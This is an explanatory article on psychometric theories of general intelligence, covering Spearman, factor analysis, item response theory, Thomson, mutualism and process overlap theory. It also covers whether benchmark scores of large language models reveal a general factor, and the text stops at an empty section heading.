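# Do AI Systems Have a General Ability? Psychometric Assumptions and Uneven Performance

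## What does it mean for one ability to lie behind many test scores?

In psychology, general ability is whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained at least partly on text to answer questions and carry out tasks, show a similar pattern. Models that do better than others at mathematics usually also do better at law and programming. Yet the same model may far outdo people at one task and fail at another that people find no harder, which is odd if a general ability lies behind its performance on both.

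The tools for thinking about this question come from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement. They predate computers and rest on assumptions that were fairly reasonable for schoolchildren but may or may not hold for software.

### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman described experiments on 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at an expensive preparatory school, and 26 adults. To find out whether people with sharper senses are also cleverer, he measured how finely they could tell apart two tones, shades or weights, and compared the results with examination marks and teachers' opinions.

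The preparatory school gave the clearest figures. The numbers below are correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the boys in the same order with the same relative gaps between them, and 0 means that a boy's place on one doesn't help predict his place on the other.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
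| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average about 0.61. Predictably, boys who were good at Latin and Greek were also good at French. Spearman emphasized a more surprising result, that boys who could hear which of two nearly identical tones was higher also did well in classics. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because each draws, to its own degree, on some common function, a principle he called the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function". One small school was limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the pitch figures came from only 22 boys. Spearman granted that the principle needed far broader evidence. He also declined to discuss what the common function was.

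The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that in every one, test scores correlated positively and a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance (the spread of scores between people) at 40 to 50%. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a higher range of 41 to 64%.

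Psychologists call the all-positive pattern the positive manifold, and the single statistical dimension that summarises it the general factor, or *g*. But *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, reports that archived tables of correlations from intelligence tests often contain low, zero and even negative entries. Carroll still found a general factor in them.

### One ability, three tests

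Spearman's idea becomes precise as an equation. For each test,

score = loading × ability + a part specific to that test

The loading is the same for everyone who takes the test, while the ability varies from person to person. The specific part covers everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this test requires. Statisticians rescale the scores and the ability to each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A score then measures how far someone is above or below the sample's average. The loading becomes the correlation between the test and the ability, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the ability accounts for.

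The model also assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with the ability and with one another. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) shows that the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Multiplying a person's scores on the two tests gives four terms. When the product is averaged over everybody, the three terms that contain a specific part come to zero, leaving the first loading times the second.

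Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a pattern-completion test 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and patterns at 0.48, and arithmetic and patterns at 0.42. Ability accounts for 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance in the three tests, an average of just under half. The average correlation between these invented tests is 0.49, similar to that in real test batteries given to people.

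A researcher sees only the correlations and has to infer the loadings from them, using methods called factor analysis. With three tests, the vocabulary loading is the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, which is 0.8. But three correlations are only just enough to determine three loadings, so checking the model takes a fourth test. If the new test has a loading of 0.5, it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives 0.168, because each product contains the same four loadings. Real data may not fit this pattern, but Spearman's four school subjects come fairly close, with products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

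Spearman took this kind of agreement as proof that a single general factor exists. As Shalizi points out, this is a logical fallacy, because something other than a single ability might also produce such correlations. Psychologists have proposed several rival explanations. A more immediate problem was that the correlations in larger batteries of tests departed from the one-factor pattern by more than sampling noise could explain.

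### Factors and components

Many studies of people and AI systems use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. The two methods serve different purposes, though their outputs look similar and writers often treat them as interchangeable. A principal component summarizes the test scores as a weighted sum, with weights that capture as much of the variance as possible. In a factor model, each score is instead a weighted sum of factors plus a part specific to that test, and the factors are assumed to cause the scores.

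The two methods give different percentages for the same data because a component summarises all the variance, including what is specific to each test, whereas a factor accounts only for what the tests share. In the three-test example, the factor accounts for 50% of the variance and the first principal component for about 66%. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives a six-test example, with loadings from 0.9 down to 0.4, in which the gap is smaller, at 45% for the factor and 52% for the component. In that example, factor analysis recovers the original loadings exactly, while the component overstates the weakest one as 0.50 instead of 0.40.

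Data from real people show the difference between a principal component and a general factor more starkly. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, analysed four short tests taken by thousands of middle-aged and older British volunteers. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance and the general factor for 40%. Comparing a component's percentage for AI systems with a factor's percentage for people will therefore make the AI systems look about 15 points "more general" because of the difference in method alone.

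Finding a general factor is also not very impressive in itself. As the notebook page *Factor Models in Statistics* points out, if all the tests correlate positively with one another, there must mathematically be a factor that correlates positively with every test. The empirical findings are that the correlations are positive, how large they are, and how much structure the factor leaves unexplained.

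### Group factors and the hierarchy

Some structure is usually left over, as Spearman himself found. At the preparatory school he compared two Latin exercises (translation and grammar) with two French ones (prose and dictation). The Latin exercises correlated with each other at 0.66 and the French at 0.71, but Latin correlated with French at only 0.59. He calculated that what the Latin exercises had in common overlapped by 74% with what the French ones had in common, and that the remaining 26% belonged to each language separately.

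Psychologists now use the term "group factor" for such a dimension, which only some of the tests in a battery share. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone turned the ad hoc additions to Spearman's model into a systematic method with several factors. The calculation is almost the same as with one factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor, plus the product of their loadings on the second, and so on. Suppose the vocabulary and arithmetic tests in the example both used long written passages, and therefore also loaded on a reading factor, at 0.4 and 0.35. Their correlation would rise from 0.56 to 0.70, while their correlations with pattern completion would not change.

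Most current accounts of human ability arrange these factors in a hierarchy. The review *Giftedness* describes Carroll's 1993 version, which has general intelligence at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. In 1997 the psychologist Kevin McGrew combined Carroll's model with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form what is now the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The number of abilities varies between versions of the theory. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* uses about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while Ilić and Gignac count roughly 16 broad ones.

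The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-known model of human abilities, places a general factor, *g*, at the top, but its makers never agreed on whether *g* corresponds to anything real. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll defended it, though with more doubt than his followers tend to remember. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* quotes him wondering whether *g* might be "merely a mathematical artifact".

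### From whole tests to single questions

The one-factor model deals in total scores. Item response theory (IRT) applies much the same idea to single questions, where the result is right or wrong. A common form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance climbs as ability rises past difficulty. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. A question whose a is close to zero is useless for measuring ability, since strong and weak test-takers do about equally well on it.

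The teaching notes *Item Response Theory* work through an example with five questions that share a discrimination (a) of about 1 and have estimated difficulties from −1.97 to −0.52. A test-taker of average ability (θ = 0) would get the easiest right 88% of the time and the hardest 63%. The model is appealing because it can estimate two people's abilities on the same scale even if they answered different questions, provided that the curve is right for both of them.

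### Benchmarks as tests, AI systems as test-takers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, each of which gives a scene and four continuations, and the task is to pick the most plausible one. In one scene, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog is running around to avoid a bath. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. Ilić and Gignac class both benchmarks under fluid reasoning in the CHC scheme. They base this on what the questions look like, which doesn't show whether a question that calls on reasoning in a child calls on the same thing in an LLM.

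Researchers can apply the same method to AI systems by replacing the table of people and their test scores with a table of systems and their benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, builds such a table from 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. Scores are percentages, and only 42% of the cells are filled. The computation is the same as for people, and so far the results look similar. Krakauer could compute 28 correlations among eight of the benchmarks, and all were positive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies, both above the usual human figure. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a factor analysis of 156 LLMs on 10 benchmarks attributes 75% of the variance to a single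 factor.

The AI models in the table, however, are an unusual sample. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on its predecessors, that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that laboratories work to raise scores on benchmarks they already know. Children in a village school, by contrast, are separate individuals who were not designed to outscore earlier classes. It is also unclear what counts as one test-taker. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of them slight variants of one another, and kept 591 for their main analysis after discarding near-duplicates by several methods.

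### What the inference takes for granted

A researcher has to make at least five assumptions to infer one underlying ability from a table of scores. *Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006) treats independence and rising response curves as the general assumptions of modern IRT, and Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* adds a single dominant trait. Comparing groups and drawing conclusions beyond the sample require further assumptions.

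1. One dimension accounts for the correlations. Once the general factor is out of the way, no sizeable group factors should remain. The assumption is always somewhat false, as Latin and French showed, so the useful question is how much remains.

2. Errors are independent once ability is fixed. Among test-takers of equal ability, success on one question should not predict success on another. Five questions about the same paragraph break this rule, because whoever misreads the paragraph is likely to miss all five. Two benchmarks could break it too, if the answers to both had found their way into the same systems' training text.

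3. Success falls as difficulty rises, and rises with ability. For a given test-taker, harder questions should bring more failures. The IRT formula guarantees a common order of difficulty only when all questions have the same a. Compare a question with a = 2 and b = 0 to one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. A test-taker at θ = 1 finds the first easier (88% against 56%), while one at θ = −2 finds it much harder (2% against 22%).

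4. The test works alike in the groups under comparison. A given ability should produce the same expected score whichever group the test-taker belongs to, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Cox and colleagues checked it for men and women before comparing how strongly ability went with brain size in each. A comparison of people with LLMs needs the same check, and has a good deal less reason to expect a pass.

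5. The tests and the test-takers are representative. A factor describes differences within a particular sample on a particular battery, and it can change with either. When Cox and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the general factor's share fell from 40% to 32%: part of what had looked like general ability was a mixture of older and younger people, men and women. Selection can also pull the other way. Spearman knew of data from Columbia University in which the correlations between subjects were weaker than his own, and he blamed the students' freedom to specialise. Natural correlations, he thought, would show only where pupils met "in every department on relatively equal terms".

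## Does a general factor show that a general ability exists?

The letter *g* stands for two things. The statistical *g* is the dimension that factor analysis extracts from a table of correlations. The causal *g* is a supposed property of a person's mind or brain, such as mental speed, that raises or lowers that person's score on every test. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) treats the statistical *g* as well established and the causal one as controversial. Researchers have proposed working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons as the cause, but none is generally accepted.

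A single cause would make test scores correlate positively, so positive correlations in people or AI systems are some evidence for a single cause. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could produce the correlations, and psychologists have worked out at least three other mechanisms in mathematical detail.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman reasoned that without a general factor, tests that shared a group factor would correlate highly and the rest would not correlate at all. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson noticed that this assumes group factors never overlap. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to keep psychology out of the argument. Each die stands for something that affects test scores, and a boy's score on a test is the total of the dice assigned to it. A die may be assigned to several tests, and one throw then counts towards all of them. Thomson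 threw all the dice again for each new boy.

The correlation between two tests then depends on how many dice they share. Suppose one test uses n₁ dice, the other uses n₂, and s dice belong to both. The dice are independent and equally variable, so the covariance is proportional to s and the two variances to n₁ and n₂. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

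r = s / √(n₁ × n₂)

Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, so they correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson distributed 145 dice over ten tests. 109 dice counted toward one test each and 36 counted toward two to five, so no die counted toward more than half of the scores. Yet the expected correlations between the tests differed by only 0.016 on average from those between ten tests that all shared the same 19 dice. He estimated that telling the two arrangements apart would require more than a thousand test-takers. He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion. The average value was 1.04, where a value of 1 indicates a general factor.

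Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the result in advance. Thomson agreed that his arrangement was not random, but replied that Spearman's criterion could not detect such arrangements. He concluded only that the mathematics did not settle whether general ability existed, not that it was a fiction.

In later versions of the theory Thomson left the arrangement to chance. Imagine that the mind contains a large number N of independent elements. Thomson called them bonds and declined to say what they were, though bits of knowledge or habits of thought would do. One test draws at random on a fraction p of them, and another test draws independently on a fraction q. The tests use pN and qN elements. Since the second test picks up a fraction q of whatever the first one used, the expected overlap is pqN. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives

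r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Two tests that each use half of the elements therefore correlate at 0.5 on average, which is about the usual figure for human tests. When there are many elements, the actual correlation will be close to this average. With 1,000 elements, it will usually be within 0.03.

√(pq) equals √p × √q, the product of one number for each test. The one-factor model has the same form, with √p and √q as the loadings. The invented vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-completion tests of the previous section had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Tests that drew on 64%, 49% and 36% of Thomson's elements would have the same three correlations, and adding a fourth test would not help tell the two models apart. In Spearman's model, 64% is the share of the variance in vocabulary scores that general ability accounts for, while in Thomson's it is the share of the mind's elements that a vocabulary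 test uses.

Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, simulated a variant with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were used in every test. Among 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical test of whether one factor was enough. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%. Shalizi thinks the model's main flaw is that it produces too clean a general factor, since scores on real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his simulated scores passed.

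### Is the general ability hidden in the elements?

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model tacitly assumes general ability. On this view, an element that can help with any test is already a small general ability, and a thousand of them are general intelligence divided into parts. The algebra gives this some support. Across people, the sum of all N elements in each person's mind correlates at √p with a test that uses a fraction p of them, and √p is also the test's loading on the general factor. The general factor in Thomson's model therefore measures something real, the overall quality of a person's elements.

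Having many causes would not make *g* unreal either. A commenter on dynomight (2021), *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, compares *g* to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, and the object then behaves in the same way whatever warmed it. But in Thomson's model, the many causes affect the scores without first combining into a common quantity. If a child improves one element, she does slightly better on the tests that use it and no better on the others. Her total score rises only because it includes the tests on which she improved.

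A stronger objection to Thomson is that people's scores don't seem to fit the idea that tests sample the mind at random. Van der Maas and colleagues list three difficulties that defenders of *g* had raised. First, some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although they should use few elements. Second, similar tasks such as repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tasks correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to widely shared elements should impair every ability to some extent.

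### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, which they call mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. An ecologist who measured many lakes might find that those with better water also had more kinds of plants and animals, and could extract a general factor of lake quality. That factor could arise because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another, without any single underlying property. Abilities may also affect one another as a child develops. Better short-term memory helps children find better strategies, which in turn let them use their memory more efficiently.

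In the model, each ability xᵢ grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at Kᵢ, a limit that depends on the person's own resources, such as the size of the relevant neural system. The second term adds the help it gets from the other abilities, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of ability j's effect on ability i. The a's set the speed of growth. Limits differ from person to person, but the M's are the same for everyone. Growth stops when the two terms cancel, which happens at

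xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so that each ability ends at its own limit plus the help from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. They drew the limits independently, so a person's limit for one ability didn't predict their limits for the others. The abilities didn't correlate when every M was zero, but when every M was 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well.

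Solving the 16 equations shows that each ability settles at (Kᵢ + 0.2S)/1.05, where S is the sum of that person's 16 limits. Because S enters every ability, any two correlate at 0.51. But S is a total of separate limits rather than a single property of the person. One person may have a high S because of memory, another because of language, and a third because they have no weak spots.

Under mutualism, unlike in Thomson's model, an improvement in one ability spreads to the others. Raising one ability's limit by a point during development would raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other 15 by 0.19.

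The simulations also produced a hierarchy of group factors under a general one when abilities of the same kind helped one another more (0.08) than abilities of different kinds (0.02). In a 1949 study, the psychologist Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and at 18. A fixed general ability doesn't obviously explain this finding, but it fits the mutualism model, in which abilities start out unrelated and become linked as they grow. However, infant tests may measure different things from adult ones, and van der Maas and colleagues admit that they chose their parameter values fairly arbitrarily. Their simulations show that mutualism could produce the positive manifold, but whether it does depends on how much abilities help one another in real children.

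### A bottleneck that many tests share

In Thomson's model the elements add up, so strength in some can make up for weakness in others. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) drops this assumption. It proposes that test questions require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer, as well as processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. One of its examples asks what comes after 2, 4, 8 and offers 9, 12, 14 and 20. The obvious answer, 16, isn't there, so the test-taker has to suppress it and find another rule, in this case that the gaps grow by two, which gives 14. Psychologists usually class this as a numerical question, though much of its difficulty has little to do with numbers.

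In this theory, a strength can still make up for a weakness, but only one of the same kind. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of meeting each kind of demand. Suppose Ann has a 90% chance of meeting a question's verbal demands and Ben has a 60% chance. If both have a 95% chance of meeting its executive demands, Ann answers correctly about 86% of the time and Ben 57%. If both have only a 40% chance, those figures fall to 36% and 24%, and the gap shrinks from 29 points to 12. Weak executive processes hold a person back on questions of every kind, which makes scores on different tests correlate. The theory also implies that the correlations should be stronger among people with weaker executive processes.

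On this view, *g* results from the correlations and does not explain them. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises several measures without causing them. They therefore interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities (Kovacs and Conway, 2019).

At least one defender of *g* has welcomed the theory, in a reply titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). If most questions depend on a small set of executive processes, that set explains much of what people had expected a general ability to explain. The disagreement is partly about whether the set is a single ability. Kovacs and Conway cite studies of tasks simple enough to involve only a few processes. These tasks hardly correlate with one another, yet each correlates with *g*, though at less than 0.30, which suggests that *g* has several independent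 sources.

### Why a general factor always turns up

All these mechanisms produce a general factor because they produce positive correlations, and positive correlations are all it takes. Shalizi's charge that *g* is a myth rests on this piece of algebra, the Perron–Frobenius theorem. The argument is easiest to follow for the first principal component, whose weights maximise its variance. If their squares add up to 1, that variance is

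1 + 2 × (the sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs of tests)

The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores with the largest variance, when the squared weights must add up to one. Each pair of tests contributes a term to that variance. If all the tests correlate positively, a pair's term is negative when its two weights have opposite signs, so giving all the weights the same sign makes the variance larger. The component must therefore give every test a positive weight, and every test must correlate positively with it. Much the same reasoning applies to factor analysis.

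The theorem doesn't specify how much of the variance the factor accounts for, so Shalizi generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests to see what was typical. On average, one factor accounted for 47% of the variance. When he capped the correlations at 0.5, the average fell to 29%. He notes that many researchers would be proud to publish a factor that accounted for that much.

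Test developers can strengthen a general factor without meaning to. In Shalizi's first random table, the factor accounted for 56% of the variance, and dropping one poorly fitting test raised that to 68%. Psychologists validate new intelligence tests partly by checking that they correlate with established ones, so they may be selecting for a strong general factor.

The theorem doesn't explain why abilities correlate. Test scores could have been uncorrelated or negatively correlated, as they would be if getting better at one thing usually meant getting worse at another. Shalizi accepts that a single cause may exist, but he argues that factor analysis is no evidence for one, just as a stopped clock is no evidence of the time even when it happens to be right.

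### Agreement between batteries and success outside the tests

Shalizi also wrote that different batteries of tests would yield different general factors, which would agree only by luck. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) had already compared the factors from three batteries taken by the same people and found that they correlated above 0.95. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson and colleagues, 2008) replicated the finding with five batteries.

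This is good evidence that *g* doesn't depend on which tests a psychologist chooses, at least when the batteries are broad. It is much weaker evidence for a single cause, because Thomson's model leads to the same result. The formula √(pq) holds for any two tests, whichever battery they come from, so one factor fits all the tests together and the general factors of the two batteries correlate perfectly. Even simple total scores correlate at 0.95 if each battery contains 20 tests and each test uses half of the elements.

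Kovacs and Conway add that factors which match statistically don't correspond to the same brain areas. They cite imaging research in which the grey matter areas associated with *g* depended partly on the tests used to measure it. Brain imaging is noisy, but a single biological cause should show up in roughly the same place each time.

The other common reply is that *g* predicts important outcomes outside testing. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes differences in measured intelligence as important predictors of life outcomes. It also reports that about half of the variance in measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80. Tredoux complains that Thomson never addressed *g*'s predictive power.

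Because the scores predict other outcomes, the tests must measure more than skill at taking tests. But a score that reflects many causes can predict as well as one that reflects a single cause. Suppose that success in some job depends on a random quarter of Thomson's elements. Success would then correlate at 0.35 with a single test that uses half of the elements, and at 0.48 with the total of ten such tests. The total predicts better because it covers more of the elements, and no general ability is involved. Shalizi suggests, not very seriously, that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life better still, though nobody would think that score was a cause of success.

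More correlations of the same kind are unlikely to show whether a general ability exists. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Experiments that change one ability and measure the effect on others would be more useful. If there is a single general ability, improving it should raise scores on all tests in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. If mutualism is right, training one ability in childhood should gradually improve others. If process overlap theory is right, improving an executive process should help most where weakness in that process had been causing mistakes.

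### Differences between people, and what goes on inside one

Denny Borsboom and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a factor describing how people differ need not describe how any one of them works. In Kovacs and Conway's example, a man called John who does better than most people on a vocabulary test will probably also do better than most at mentally rotating shapes. Correlations between test scores support this claim about how John compares with other people, but they don't show that he used the same general ability on both tests.

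Other evidence suggests that there may be no general ability. Brain damage can impair one patient's spatial abilities and leave verbal ones intact, and do the reverse to another patient. This would be hard to explain if both kinds of test relied on one ability. Someone who believes in a general ability can answer that the damage affected only specific abilities. Kovacs and Conway accept this kind of answer for differences between the sexes but find it less convincing for brain damage.

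Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, also denied that it was a mental process. He wrote that researchers could discover a process by observing one person, but needed to observe several people to discover a factor. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still be able to think and remember but would have no *g*, because there would be no one else to compare them with.

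A factor analysis can also fail to detect an ability that everyone needs for a task. Solving another of Kovacs and Conway's puzzles requires telling red, green and yellow apart. Colour vision explains none of the differences in scores among people with normal sight, but it might explain most of the differences among people with varying degrees of colour blindness.

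## Do AI systems that do well on one test do well on others?

Yes, and their scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's do. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on all the leading models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the firm's July 2026 results for the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, which ranged from academic knowledge and scientific programming to paid professional work. All 66 correlations between the benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.79. The average for people is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

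Some benchmark scores barely correlate. In Krakauer's data, the programming benchmark HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. Still, researchers disagree much less about whether scores correlate than about how many factors explain the correlations, with answers ranging from one to eight.

### Three factors in 2023, a general factor in 2024

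*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension (33%) covered tasks such as answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles. Language modelling (31%) was mainly predicting the next piece of a text, and reasoning (17%) covered mathematics and abstract patterns.

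Twenty-nine models is a very small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. But a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into roughly the same three groups.

Burnell and colleagues concluded that LLM capabilities are not monolithic, but the three factors they found were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlated at 0.22 with language modelling. Spearman's arithmetic for three tests also works for three factors. If a general factor explains these correlations, its correlation with comprehension is √(0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22), or almost exactly 1, and its correlations with reasoning and language modelling are 0.51 and 0.43. The results are therefore compatible with a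 general factor, but it would be nearly the same as comprehension. The numbers are rough, and three correlations are too few to test whether a general factor exists.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models from March 2024, with 12 tests. They expected a general factor above four group factors taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. This structure failed because the calculation gave two of the group factors negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor alone also fitted the data badly.

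The model that fit had a general factor behind all 12 tests and one group factor for the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. The group factor's average loading was 0.50. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different sample, reported a general factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac chose their final model after seeing the data, and they allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor is therefore more certain than the exact structure of the rest of the model.

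Categories from human psychology were a poor guide in both studies. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, the test about plausible continuations, as fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge. In the 2023 analysis, HellaSwag loaded at 0.88 on comprehension and about zero on reasoning.

### Is the general factor really stronger than in people?

The 591 models' scores on different tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the human figure. Part of the difference comes from chance errors in scores, which lower correlations. The LLM tests had little chance error because many of them had hundreds or thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac give a median reliability of 0.97 for the LLM tests, where 1 means no error. For the subtests of the Wechsler scales, the best-known human intelligence test, they cite 0.88 from the manual and 0.75 to 0.80 in practice.

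Dividing a correlation by the tests' reliability gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without measurement error. The average correlation for LLMs rises from 0.73 to 0.75, and the average for humans rises to between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on which reliability figure is right. Measurement error therefore explains some of the gap between LLMs and humans, but probably not all.

The LLM battery was also narrow. It had no spatial tests, and three of its mathematics scores drew on the same set of elementary problems. Ilić and Gignac reply that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, also a narrow battery, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. But correcting those figures for error gives a range of 0.63 to 0.80, which includes the LLM figure. It isn't clear from a like-for-like comparison that LLMs have a stronger general factor than people.

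### One large factor in 2026

Recent studies have newer models and harder tests, and most of them find one dominant factor. The factor analysis of 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, first posted in March 2026, also used Artificial Analysis data. Its single factor, with 75% of the variance, had these loadings:

| Benchmark | Main content | Loading |
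|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 0.93 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.92 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.88 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench | tasks on a computer's command line | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | hard exam questions | 0.83 |
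| τ-Bench | customer service with software tools | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 0.77 |

Even the two lowest loadings imply a correlation of 0.63 between answering expert questions and handling customer service.

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that academic ones don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitated paid work, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis, including the hypothesis that these four would form a group factor. They didn't form one under the rule chosen in advance, and they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance in all twelve.

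*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat lower figure from a much broader set of tests. The study ran 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and one factor explained almost 70% of the variance. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include the strongest current systems. A preliminary check suggested that the results apply to those models too.

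The two studies of Artificial Analysis data used each model's total score on a benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzed more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. It compared how well six possible structures reproduced the correlations between questions and predicted held-back answers. A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark reproduced the correlations worst. A single factor did better, and a general factor plus one factor for each benchmark did better still. The most flexible structure, which also let the benchmark factors correlate, reproduced the correlations best but predicted the held-back answers much less well, a sign that it was fitting noise.

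Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred a structure with a general factor and a factor for each benchmark. But when they shuffled the questions randomly among the benchmarks, the flexible structures still fitted well. This implies that what questions share beyond the general factor depends only partly on which benchmark they come from, so a factor named after a benchmark may not be a distinct ability.

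A strong general factor also doesn't establish which models are best. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for differences in how contributors had built and tuned them. Of the models in the top 1% of the public leaderboard, only one stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%.

### Tests borrowed from neuropsychology

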